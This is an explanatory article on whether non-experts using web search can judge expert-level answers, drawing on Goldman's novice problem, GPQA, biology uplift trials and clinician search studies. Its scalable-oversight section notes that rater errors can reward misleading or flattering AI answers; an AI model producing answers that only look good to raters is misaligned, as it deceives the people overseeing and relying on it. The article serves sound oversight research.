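# Non-experts using web search and tools to judge expert-level answers

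## What it means for a non-expert to judge an expert answer with search

People often have to decide whether to believe an answer that they could not have worked out themselves. Researchers in medicine, law, education and search engines have asked, mostly separately, how well people do this and how much the web helps them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same questions. Here, a non-expert, or layperson, is someone without training in the field of the question, even if they are an expert in another field. For example, a physicist is a non-expert in contract law.

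Suppose a woman with no medical training looks after her father, who takes a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. His doctor has now prescribed an antibiotic. She asks a chatbot whether he can take the two together, and it confidently says yes, giving two sentences of pharmacology in support. She has a web browser and half an hour to check the answer before the first antibiotic tablet is due.

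### Answering, judging and choosing

Her task is to judge one answer that she has been given. This is easy to confuse with two similar tasks. If she had asked nobody, she would have had to answer the question herself, perhaps with search but with no answer to check. If the leaflet in the antibiotic's box warned against statins, she would have to choose between two answers that cannot both be right.

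These tasks require different amounts of knowledge. To answer unaided, she must first work out which words to search for. The chatbot's reply contains those words, and any contradiction between the reply and the leaflet also shows her where to look. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) grants that choosing between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than answering from scratch, since the person choosing can build on whatever both sides accept. Much of the work on supervising AI relies on a similar hope. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that its methods typically exploit some special structure in the problem, such as evaluation being easier than generation.

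But a supplied answer can also bias the reader. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult two-option questions on which the language model GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and let them talk with the model before answering. A randomly chosen half first read arguments the model had written for both options. This improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong but brought no overall advantage, so seeing both sides presumably made people less accurate where the model was right.

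How hard an answer is to judge depends on the claim as much as on the task. If a drug reference lists the statin and the antibiotic as a dangerous pair, the chatbot's answer is lookup-checkable, meaning that one or a few findable sources can confirm or refute it without specialist reasoning. If the answer depends on the father's kidneys, his dose and a third drug, there may be no page that states it, and she would have to combine several facts as a pharmacist does. The hardest cases are search-resistant questions, which skilled people outside the field usually get wrong even with unrestricted web access. The GPQA benchmark is a set of graduate science questions written to be search-resistant.

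### Goldman's novice and two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes a novice who must decide which of two people to trust more when both claim expertise but contradict each other, and must do so without becoming an expert. Goldman defines an expert as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs about the domain and the skill to apply them to new questions. Scientists can test a colleague's reliability against what they themselves know, but a novice has no opinions in the domain, or too little confidence in them to use them that way.

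Goldman holds that most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. Suppose the chatbot's argument is that this antibiotic does not block the enzyme that breaks down the statin. The woman may understand the sentence but be unable to tell whether it is correct. Even if it is, she does not know whether the drugs interact by some other route that a pharmacologist would have raised at once. So she can seldom get what Goldman calls direct justification, where the argument itself justifies her in believing the conclusion.

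A non-expert can still use indirect evidence about the experts themselves. One disputant may answer every objection while the other answers none, and other experts may agree with one side. Credentials show that people in the field have vouched for someone. An expert's interests also matter. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. A layperson today cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly, and an astronomer whose predictions are repeatedly right must know something about eclipses.

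A search engine makes agreement very cheap to find, and Goldman shows how easily it misleads. Let H be the claim that the drugs are safe together, and let X and Y be two sources that both affirm it. The weight of X's testimony is a likelihood ratio, the probability that X affirms H if H is true divided by the probability that X affirms it if H is false:

P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

Adding Y multiplies this by a second ratio:

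P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

If Y always copies X, both of these probabilities are 1 and the second ratio is 1, so Y adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y copies only some of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to repeat X when X is wrong as when X is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a health site affirms a true claim of this kind 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. For a reader who began at even odds, one such site raises the probability of H to 80%, and a second, independent site raises it to 94%. Ten sites that took their text from the first leave it at 80%. The woman with the browser sees eleven pages that agree, and she can rarely tell whether they are independent or copied.

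Levy turns this into a general objection. He accepts that people use Goldman's criteria and that the criteria are sound, but argues that using them well in a real dispute takes the expertise they were supposed to replace. A well-prepared industry spokesman will out-argue a genuine scientist who debates badly. Scientists constantly depend on one another for good reasons, so only someone inside a field can tell when its consensus has become herding. In his view, the criteria merely extend trust from sources a person already trusts to new ones, which helps people who already trust reliable sources.

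Goldman's examples are mostly public controversies such as climate change, where the wrong side has practised advocates, and his argument has less force for a question about two common drugs. A daughter who already trusts the national drug reference can extend that trust to its interaction table in a few minutes. Goldman holds that a statement is esoteric only relative to somebody's position, and a browser changes the daughter's position. We can't settle by philosophical argument alone how much it changes her position, or for which questions.

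### Measuring what search adds

To measure the effect of search, a researcher needs a score without it and a score with it. In a before-and-after design, the same people answer, then search, then answer again. This removes the differences between people, but the second attempt also benefits from extra time and another look at the question, so some of the gain may not come from search. A researcher can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to work with or without search, under the same time limit, and comparing the groups. This design needs more participants, because one group may by chance be more able than the other. The two designs also work well together. Recchia and colleagues asked for each person's probabilities before and after the conversation, and randomly assigned who read the arguments for both sides.

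Raw scores then need to be corrected for guessing. The usual method, which Frary explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, a teaching module for the National Council on Measurement in Education, subtracts 1/(N − 1) of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, where N is the number of options per question. A blind guesser gains one mark with probability 1/N and otherwise loses 1/(N − 1) of a mark, so their expected score is zero. Forty right out of 100 four-option questions becomes 40 − 60/3 = 20, and 60 right out of 100 two-option questions also becomes 60 − 40 = 20.

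The arithmetic treats every wrong answer as a blind guess, even when the person has ruled out two options with a quick search. It also doesn't remove the luck from a short test. *Outer space: You guessed it*, in the mathematics magazine *Plus*, gives the variance of a blind guesser's corrected total as T/(N − 1) for T questions with N options each. For ten four-option questions, the standard deviation is about 1.8 marks, or 18 percentage points, which is larger than many plausible effects of search.

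People judging supplied answers should be compared with someone who accepts every answer, rather than with chance. If a chatbot is right on 75% of the questions, that person scores 75% without reading the answers. Recchia and colleagues therefore want any method of checking to beat simple deference.

Scores from different studies become comparable once they stand in relation to what experts achieve. The gap closed is the gain from search divided by the distance between non-experts without search and experts:

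gap closed = (score with search − score without search) / (expert score − score without search)

Suppose non-experts score 40% without search and 50% with it, and experts score 90%. Search has then closed 10 points of a 50-point gap, or one fifth. If the questions had four options, correcting for guessing would change the scores to 20%, 33.3% and 86.7%, but the ratio would still be one fifth because the correction shifts and stretches all scores alike. Burns and colleagues use the same ratio, which they call "performance gap recovered", for strong AI models that learn from the labels of weak ones.

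The gap closed measures only the net effect of search. The ten points in the example may mean that search corrected ten wrong answers in every hundred, or that it corrected twenty and made ten right answers wrong. Right answers that become wrong are a sign of over-reliance, which is accepting a wrong answer from a source or an AI when one would have done better alone. The ratio also leaves out calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right.

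It also depends heavily on the expert score. If the experts score 65% instead of 90%, the same ten points close two fifths of the gap. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement in AI systems, paid 24 specialists to read up on their task's field for 4 to 16 hours before attempting it, assigned at least two people to each task and used the best attempt as the expert score. That sets a much higher ceiling than the average score of whichever professionals were available. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, requires developers who give a human baseline to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and what qualifications they had. For experts, developers must also state the exact field, because otherwise a reader cannot tell what "expert level" refers to.

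### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

AI developers need such measurements because they use human ratings to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the ones they rated highly. Burns and colleagues observe that this works very well when raters can tell good behaviour from bad, but that they couldn't do so for a million lines of complicated code. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that ratings that miss errors do harm because they reward answers that only look good, including misleading and flattering ones. Developers also test models by having people rate their answers, so the errors that raters miss can affect both training and testing.

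Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. Such supervision is hard to test because researchers can't tell whether it worked when nobody knows the right answer. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed getting around this problem with a method called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for a way for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgements. For example, people who know very little physics might try to train a model to answer physics questions as well as physicists could train it to.

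In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version. Participants answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that runs up to professional level, first with a chatbot and then, on a new set of questions, without a chatbot or web search. They averaged 57% alone and 75% with the chatbot, which scored 66% at best by itself. Measured against an expert score of 90%, using the chatbot closed a little over half of the gap. Both the 57% and the 90% are uncertain, however. The 90% was an estimate of what a committee of experts might score, and the 57% excludes one of the five participants, whom the researchers left out because a score of 84% unassisted suggested too much expertise. Participants' confidence also rose with the chatbot, from 54% to 80%, and even when the group's pooled answer had the highest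 possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

These participants may not have been judging the chatbot's answers. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to be right on MMLU questions when the conversation went beyond one turn. They suspect that people simply answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. This strategy can make a team more accurate than either member alone without anyone detecting an error. Hard questions may also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern does not prove that people used this strategy. But because the strategy could also produce a large gain from assistance, such a gain is weak evidence that people can check answers.

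More recent work keeps the design but changes who plays the non-expert and the expert. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, studied people who want a website but cannot write a professional specification for it. In most of the trials, one language model played the non-expert and another did the expert's marking. Breaking the job into small multiple-choice decisions raised the share of requirements met from 36% to 55% with one of the three models tested. Such trials are easy to repeat, but their validity depends on how faithfully a model imitates a non-expert.

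Web search fits awkwardly with the strict design set out by Bowman and colleagues. In that design, non-experts may use no help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written, and the web is full of expert writing. A non-expert who checks a chatbot's claim about statins against a drug reference is relying on a pharmacologist's judgement, so a study that allows this measures how much existing expertise can help an outsider. Search-resistant questions come closer to the strict design because non-experts can still use the web, but no page simply gives the answer.

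## Graduate science questions written to resist web search

The best-known search-resistant questions come from GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a benchmark that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. AI developers have used it mainly to compare language models, but Rein and colleagues also directly tested how well skilled outsiders could answer the questions using the web.

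### Building and testing GPQA

People who held or were studying for a doctorate in a field wrote the questions. For each question, the writer gave one correct answer and three wrong ones that they tried to make attractive to someone outside the field. Two other experts in the same field then answered the question independently. If both chose the writer's answer, the question probably had a single defensible answer and the writer had probably got it right.

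Next, three experts in other sciences tried the same question. They could use any website but no language models, and they spent an average of 37 minutes per question. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, says that having experts try one another's questions showed that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. This process was also slow and expensive, which is one reason few benchmarks have human scores of this quality.

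The makers wanted questions that experts could answer and outsiders could not, so they needed to test the questions on both groups. A question that experts miss may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, and one that outsiders get right may be easy to look up.

Unlike typical laypeople, GPQA's non-experts had most of the general skills needed to search for scientific information. They could read a scientific paper, follow the mathematics and recognise a reputable source, so when they failed, the most likely reason is that they lacked knowledge of the particular field. Someone with no scientific training would presumably do worse.

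Rein and colleagues found that the non-experts answered 34% of the questions correctly and the experts 65%. Expert accuracy rises to 74% after discounting mistakes the experts acknowledged afterwards.

### How far search took the non-experts

A blind guesser would get 25% of four-option questions right. The non-experts scored 9 points above that and the experts 40 points above it. The non-experts therefore achieved this share of the experts' margin over chance:

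(34 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 9/40, or about 22%

With the higher expert figure of 74%, the share falls to 18%.

The share of the gap that search closed is uncertain because the non-experts have no score without the web. If they would have done no better than guessing, search closed 22% of the gap. If their general scientific knowledge would have earned them 30%, search closed only 4 points of a 35-point gap, or 11%. Search could have closed more than 22% only if they would have scored below chance without it, which is possible because the wrong options were meant to tempt them. If they would have scored 20%, search closed 14 points of a 45-point gap, or 31%. On any of these assumptions, most of the gap remained after more than half an hour of searching.

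These scores don't show where the non-experts went wrong, but how the questions were written suggests two reasons. A GPQA question usually requires several facts and some reasoning that connects them, whereas a simpler claim, such as a single sentence that a crowd worker fact-checks, can be settled by finding one page. A physicist may find every relevant fact about a chemical reaction and still not know which one determines the outcome.

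The second reason is that the question writers designed the wrong options to seem plausible to non-experts. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical method for finding faulty answer keys from how weaker and stronger language models answer each question. It flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA questions it covered. On these, the weaker models answered almost at random, while the stronger ones tended to choose the same plausible wrong option. If people behave the same way, a little searching could make them more likely to get a question wrong, because they learn just enough to find the wrong option convincing.

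When the strong models disagreed with the answer key, the models may sometimes have been right. The auditors assumed that the GPQA keys were correct, partly because non-experts could not reliably settle such disputes, just as they could not reliably answer the questions.

The experts' 65% may understate what experts can do. They disagreed with the question writer's answer about a third of the time, and they acknowledged only some of those cases as their own mistakes. In the others, the answer key may have been wrong, or the question may have fallen outside the expert's specialism. Better-matched experts might have scored higher, which would widen the gap between experts and the non-experts, who scored 34%.

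### Why scores on the Diamond subset mislead

Most published results now come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, chose the subset because its questions are hard and have unambiguous answers. According to the company's *GPQA Diamond* page, a question was included only if the expert validators had answered it correctly and no more than one of the three non-experts had. The subset is a sensible choice for comparing models, but it has a serious problem as a measure of what non-experts can do, because its questions were selected partly on the non-experts' failure to answer them.

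Suppose three people guess blindly at 64 questions of equal difficulty. On average, 27 questions get no right answers, 27 get one, 9 get two, and 1 gets three. The Diamond rule discards the ten questions that at least two people got right and keeps the other 54. Of the 162 answers to those 54 questions, 27 were right. The group's score is therefore 17%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, although nobody's ability has changed.

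The distortion can be much larger for people who know something. If each of the three had an even chance of answering any question correctly, they would score 50% overall but only 25% on the questions that survived the rule, the same as blind guessers. A new group of equally able people would score 50% on those questions, because their answers played no part in the selection.

Diamond questions are no doubt harder for non-experts than the ones left out. But the original non-experts' scores on them reflect bad luck as well as difficulty, and only testing new non-experts could separate the two. The selection rule also inflates expert scores, since questions were included only if experts answered them correctly. Together, these effects exaggerate the gap between the groups.

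The two sets are easy to confuse. The *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, another company that tests models, gives the scores on the 198 questions as 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, but those are the scores for GPQA as a whole. Under Diamond's selection rule, at most one in three non-experts answered each question correctly, so their average on Diamond cannot exceed 33.3%.

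### What GPQA can tell us about judging an AI's answers

The best language models now score close to the maximum on the benchmark. In September 2026 Vals AI put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on Diamond with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. On the same list GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, scored 31%. Artificial Analysis gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 96.3%. Burnham dates the benchmark's saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after its release, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated". Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists it among legacy evaluations.

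A physicist with a chemistry question of this kind will now do far better by asking a good model than by searching the web for half an hour. A person who accepted every answer from the leading model on Diamond would be wrong on nine of the 198 questions. To do better, she would have to find some of those nine errors without overruling many of the 189 right answers. If she replaced the model's answers with her own, her score would fall sharply.

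GPQA provides no direct evidence on whether non-experts can find errors in expert-level answers, because its non-experts answered questions themselves and did not judge answers they were given. The four options helped them somewhat, since they could search for terms in the options and rule some out. But they never saw an argument for any of the options.

An argument for an answer could make it easier to judge by breaking a hard question into steps, some of which a reader may be able to check. A fluent, well-organised argument could also make a wrong answer harder to spot. GPQA's 34% should therefore not be read as the share of an AI's answers that a non-expert can judge correctly. Recchia and colleagues tested such judgements more directly by having freelancers judge an AI's answers in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban.

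### Giving novices more time

Perhaps 37 minutes is too short, since a person who has to learn the basics of a field before attempting a question may need a whole afternoon. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people considerably longer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, which works on biological security. They wanted to know how much language models help novices beyond what the internet offers, so they also had to measure how well novices do with the internet alone.

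The study defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, a much less demanding definition than GPQA's. Ten of the participants, mostly from fields such as English, film, communications and psychology, worked through six sets of questions over two months, each alternating between two conditions from one task to the next. In one condition they could use ordinary websites but not language models or the AI summaries in search results. In the other they could also use several leading models of mid-2025.

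Another 47 participants had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. They did longer coding tasks, and each worked in only one of the two conditions.

For two of the question sets, the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the researchers also had scores from experts, who could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

| | Novices, internet only | Novices with language models | Experts |
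|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Time allowed per question | up to 90 minutes | up to 90 minutes | 15 to 30 minutes |

With the internet alone, novices scored less than a quarter of the experts' score on the first test and about a third of it on the second. With language models, they outscored the experts on both. On a third test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the experts still scored higher, at 32.5% against 25.3%.

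These percentages look very low partly because of the marking. Each question has between 4 and 10 statements, and a participant must identify every true one and no false ones to earn the mark, so someone who gets four statements out of five right scores zero. If a question has five statements and a person judges each correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of earning the mark is p⁵. A person who judges 55% of statements correctly would then score 5%, while 74% would give a score of 22% and 77% a score of 27%. These are close to the three scores on the virology test.

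Under these simplified assumptions, the novices with only the internet did barely better than chance on each statement, and the experts were right about three quarters of the time. "Four times the score" therefore makes the experts' lead sound larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, which counts the changes needed to correct a participant's answer. The novices with language models did better on that measure too, in every comparison, so the benefit does not depend on the strict marking.

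Zhang and colleagues describe novices with language models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this headline figure is a ratio of odds. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold.

The comparison with experts is the weaker part of the result because the novices had at least three times as long per question. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a human baseline may be artificially low if people lack enough time, suitable tools or a strong incentive. Experts with 90 minutes might well have kept their lead over the novices with language models. They would also have been further ahead of the novices who had only the internet, so the experts' shorter time limit makes the gap that remains after search look smaller than it is.

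The study is also limited because just ten non-scientists produced all the novice scores in the table. Having them answer more questions makes the estimate for those ten people more precise, but the sample is still only ten novices. Two participants attempted each of the 60 virology questions, so a score of 5.1% represents at most about six right answers.

The participants also knew which condition they were in, and most of those doing the written tasks were paid by the hour, with no bonus for accuracy. People may give up sooner when they have just used a language model and must now work without it. Some participants had experience testing language models, which may have made the models more useful to them than to other novices. These problems alone are unlikely to explain an advantage as large as the one on these two tests, but its exact size is uncertain.

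### What happened as the hours passed

Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best answer and their confidence in it. Scores stayed largely flat after the first half hour for those with only the internet, while those with language models kept improving on most of the tests.

The participants' notes suggest why. One who had only the internet wrote that the sources were far too complex to understand and that the best method was to eliminate options. Another wrote that, with no background knowledge, they could only start sifting through papers and articles. They had found expert material but couldn't use it because it was, in Goldman's terms, esoteric to them. More time helps little if each new page is just as hard to understand. These are only individual comments, however, and the participants knew the researchers were interested in language models.

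The flat scores do not rule out a benefit from more time. Participants could stop once they felt they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly record, so many may not have used their full allowance. Under the strict marking, someone who slowly corrected two statements out of five would still show no improvement. Ninety minutes is also far shorter than a course of study. The scores do show that these participants, using their own search methods, soon got most of what they were going to get from the web.

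The 13 hours applied only to a long coding task for participants who could program. On that task, novices with only the internet scored 58.2% and those with language models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Before starting, everyone received the published paper the task was based on and had up to two hours to study it. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result, because participants had to interpret a paper rather than find the relevant literature.

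If they are right, finding the right source is a large part of what experts can do and novices can't. Once somebody has chosen the source, an able outsider may get quite far with it. But this task had only about 15 participants, who were programmers with a scientific or technical education. Their results can't be compared directly with those of the ten people who answered the virology questions. On another coding task, which had a five-hour limit and no such paper, the group with language models averaged 78% and the group without them averaged 17%.

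### Confidence, and models working alone

Both groups were badly overconfident. When participants with only the internet said they were 100% confident, they were right about 35% of the time. Those with language models were right about 45% of the time at the same stated confidence, so they were somewhat better calibrated, but they claimed very high confidence much more often. A supervisor who relied on such people to say when they were unsure would miss many of their errors in either condition.

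The novices with language models were, in effect, judging supplied answers. Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of them tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Yet models working alone often did better than novices working with them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the models alone scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the models alone scored 60.5% and the assisted novices 42.2%.

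On these two tests, the novices would have done better to copy a strong model's answers. Zhang and colleagues report that greater deference was associated with higher scores, and suspect that people relied on the models too little. If so, much of the novices' checking hurt their scores by leading them to reject correct answers.

Participants may also have lost accuracy by leaving out part of the question when asking the model, or by choosing a weaker model than the one that did best alone. The researchers did not compare each answer a participant saw with the one that participant submitted, so it is hard to say how much accuracy was lost in judging the answers and how much in asking the questions.

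The pattern had exceptions. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the assisted novices scored 41.3%, almost the same as the models' average of 41.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, they scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. This is the only result that might show novices improving on a model's answers, but the evidence is weak. This part of the study had only 18 questions, and the researchers ended it early because a few participants found questions from the exam posted in full on the web.

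All of these tests were done at a computer, but much expertise is practical. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Half were studying biological subjects, but most were undergraduates. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core sequence of tasks (6.6%), as did 4 of the 77 who also had language models (5.2%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. When the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful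 resource. Some people learned a good deal this way, and 55% of the internet-only group succeeded at one of the individual tasks. But the trial had no expert group, so it is unknown how much of the gap between novices and experts they closed.

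## How experts and novices search the web in a specialised field

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology study, who had only the internet, made little progress after the first half hour. Experts do better partly because they already know many of the answers. They may also search better, and search engine and browser logs show how their searches differ from other people's.

### What search logs show

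White, Dumais and Teevan (2009), in *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*, used logs of ordinary web use to compare experts and non-experts in medicine, finance, law and computer science. The logs didn't record people's professions, so the researchers inferred expertise from the sites people visited. Palotti, Hanbury and colleagues (2015) explain in *How Users Search and What They Search for in the Medical Domain* that the 2009 study counted people as medical experts if their searches led to PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and as computer science experts if their searches led to the ACM Digital Library, a collection of computing papers.

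In *Domain expertise determination* (2012), a patent on estimating people's expertise from their browsing, the same three researchers describe how experts search. Experts' queries tend to be longer, more technical and more directed. Experts also have longer sessions, visit more sites and branch more often, which means following a link, going back and following another. When they search in their own field, they often check one source against another.

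Some of these differences follow from how the log study identified experts. People whose searches lead to PubMed will visit more technical sites, and probably type the words that biomedical papers use. Palotti and colleagues add that about a third of PubMed's users are thought to be laypeople, and that medical researchers rely on it more than practising doctors do. They compare a family doctor to a software developer, who can work well without opening the ACM Digital Library. The medical "experts" in the logs were therefore probably a mixture of researchers, some doctors and some patients.

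White and colleagues counted a search session as successful if it ended with a click on a link. By this measure, experts did better than non-experts only in their own field. A finance expert searching for medical information did no better than other non-experts, and possibly worse. If the experts' advantage came only from more education or more practice with search engines, they should have had it in every field.

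But a final click does not show that the person found the right answer. A search counts as successful if the person ends on a misleading page and believes it, but not if they read the correct answer in the list of results and close the browser. The measure also does not count comparing sources, which may be where experts gain most.

Palotti and colleagues identified experts by the search engine they used, comparing logs from engines built for different audiences. Two of the engines served mainly laypeople, one helped doctors find medical evidence and one helped radiologists find images. The researchers concluded that medical experts are more persistent than laypeople and interact more with the search engine.

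Search engine design may explain part of that difference. Lau, Coiera and colleagues (2010), in *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*, randomly assigned 75 clinicians to two versions of a medical search system. One version made them choose a source, such as PubMed or a textbook, before each search. The other made them choose a task, such as diagnosis, and searched several sources at once. Clinicians averaged 5.5 searches per question with the first version and 3.0 with the second, so running many searches is not in itself a sign of expertise.

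### What knowledge adds at each stage of a search

A searcher has to name the problem, choose search terms, pick results, read them and decide when to stop. Knowledge of the field helps in a different way at each stage.

Suppose a man whose mother has Lou Gehrig's disease wants to know how much the drug riluzole could help her. He searches for "Lou Gehrig's disease treatment" and finds pages for patients and families, which explain the disease and mention that riluzole can slow it but don't answer his question. A neurologist uses the disease's medical name, searches for "amyotrophic lateral sclerosis riluzole survival", and finds clinical trials that can answer the man's question, because they report how long patients lived with and without the drug and which patients took part.

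In their patent, White and colleagues propose that a search engine use these two names for the disease to judge a searcher's expertise. The technical name would return more technical pages, and the common name would return pages suited to laypeople. This would make the first results easier for most people to read, but it would also further separate the technical literature from the lay literature. They also suggest adding a separate section of expert results for novices who want to go further.

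The man at least knows the disease's name. Someone who knows only that their hand is weak and their muscles twitch has to search by symptoms, and the results may lead them from an ordinary symptom to a frightening disease. This is a particular problem for lay diagnosis.

A chatbot's reply could give the man the technical terms, but he would still read the trials as a layperson. A search engine that estimated expertise from vocabulary would also wrongly classify him as an expert and show him fewer of the introductory pages he needs.

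Choosing search terms well takes more than knowing a few technical words. Palotti and colleagues describe a study by Wildemuth, who observed microbiology students before a course, at the end of it and six months later. At all three points, the students' most common tactic was to narrow the results by adding another concept to the query. But before the course, they chose less useful concepts and made more mistakes when revising a query than they did once they knew more about the subject.

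Experts can sometimes avoid having to pick from a long list of results. Bhavnani, whose work Palotti and colleagues also summarise, studied people searching for health information and for things to buy. Those who knew the topic often went straight to a suitable site, such as the US government's MedlinePlus for health questions, while laypeople began with Google. Laypeople could quickly learn the names of a few such sites, so this may be one of the easier expert advantages to teach.

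Even professionals find it difficult to judge what they read. In *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*, McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2013) asked family doctors and other primary care physicians to choose the three articles that best answered a question about treatment. Fewer than half of the original studies they chose met basic standards, such as assigning patients to treatments at random. About a third of the review articles they chose met the standards. Some searches may have returned few better articles, so these figures do not measure the physicians' judgement alone.

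Prior beliefs also affect how people search and interpret what they find. *Manipulating Google's Knowledge Graph Box to Counter Biased Information Processing* summarises research in which clinicians' conclusions depended on their prior beliefs, how long they spent on a document and where it appeared in the results. In another study it covers, people who began a health search with a strong hypothesis tended to look for evidence supporting it and to interpret the results as confirming it. A person checking an AI's answer also starts with a specific hypothesis, and may search in the same one-sided way.

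Finally, a searcher has to know when to give up on a line of search and when there is enough evidence. Duggan and Payne tested people on factual questions about music and football and, according to Palotti and colleagues, found that those who knew the topic recognised unfruitful searches sooner. Knowing when to stop is harder if the evidence conflicts. One question in Lau and colleagues' experiment was whether glucosamine, a common supplement, alters the course of osteoarthritis. The expected answer was that the evidence conflicts, so someone who stopped at the first clear answer from a respectable source would have got it wrong.

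### Clinicians before and after searching

Logs provide little evidence of whether people reach the right answer, but several experiments have tested this with clinicians. In *Do Online Information Retrieval Systems Help Experienced Clinicians Answer Clinical Questions?*, Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005) gave 75 doctors and senior nurses eight clinical scenarios. The participants answered each question before and after using an online retrieval system. Lau and colleagues, who appear to describe the same experiment, report that the clinicians had an average of 17 years' experience and were asked to spend no more than ten minutes on a question. One question asked which device best delivers inhaled medicine to a child during a moderate asthma attack.

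Correct answers rose from 29% to 50% with search, which closed about 30% of the gap to a perfect score. The participants still got half of the questions wrong even though they had medical training and a search system that gave them medical sources, so a realistic expert score on such questions may be far below 100%.

Westbrook and colleagues also counted how answers changed:

| Before searching | After searching | Share of all answers |
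|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 33% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40% |
| Right | Right | 21% |
| Right | Wrong | 7% |

These shares give only a rough idea of the harm, because they do not exactly match the overall scores. Gaining 33 points and losing 7 would raise the score by 26 points, not 21. Only 7% of all answers went from right to wrong, but few answers were right at first, so about a quarter of the clinicians' right answers became wrong.

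Search also reduced the differences between professions. Before searching, family doctors answered 41% of the questions correctly, hospital doctors 35% and the nurses 17%. Afterwards, the three groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The nurses were specialists with clinical experience, so their improvement shows that search can help people who understand the field but lack some specific knowledge, and is only weak evidence about people with no medical background.

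McKibbon and colleagues' experiment also tested how much a second attempt helps without searching. 110 physicians answered 14 yes-or-no questions about treatment, searched PubMed for four of them and then answered all 14 again. Their accuracy rose from 50% to about 60% on the questions they searched, but hardly changed on the others, going from 65.4% to 64.6%.

That ten-point gain depends on which questions the physicians searched. The researchers gave nearly all of them two questions they had answered correctly and two they had answered wrongly, without telling them which were which. After searching, the physicians changed 18.5% of their right answers to wrong ones and 38.5% of their wrong answers to right ones. Before searching, however, they had answered 62.3% of all the questions correctly. At the same rates of change, searching every question would have given them a score of:

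62.3% × (1 − 0.185) + 37.7% × 0.385 = 65.3%

The gain would then be three points instead of ten. Anyone who started above about 68% would have lowered their score by searching every question, because they would have changed more answers from right to wrong than the reverse. If people revised an AI's answers at these rates and the AI was right 90% of the time, their revisions would lower the accuracy to about 77%, although people may treat an AI's answers differently from their own.

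Search made almost no difference in a smaller experiment by McKibbon and Fridsma, reported in *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*. The 23 physicians could use any sources they liked and took about 13 minutes per question, but their correct answers rose only from 18 out of 46 to 19. With so few answers, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. Westbrook and colleagues' participants may also have gained more because many of their sources summarised the evidence, whereas PubMed users have to find and interpret individual papers.

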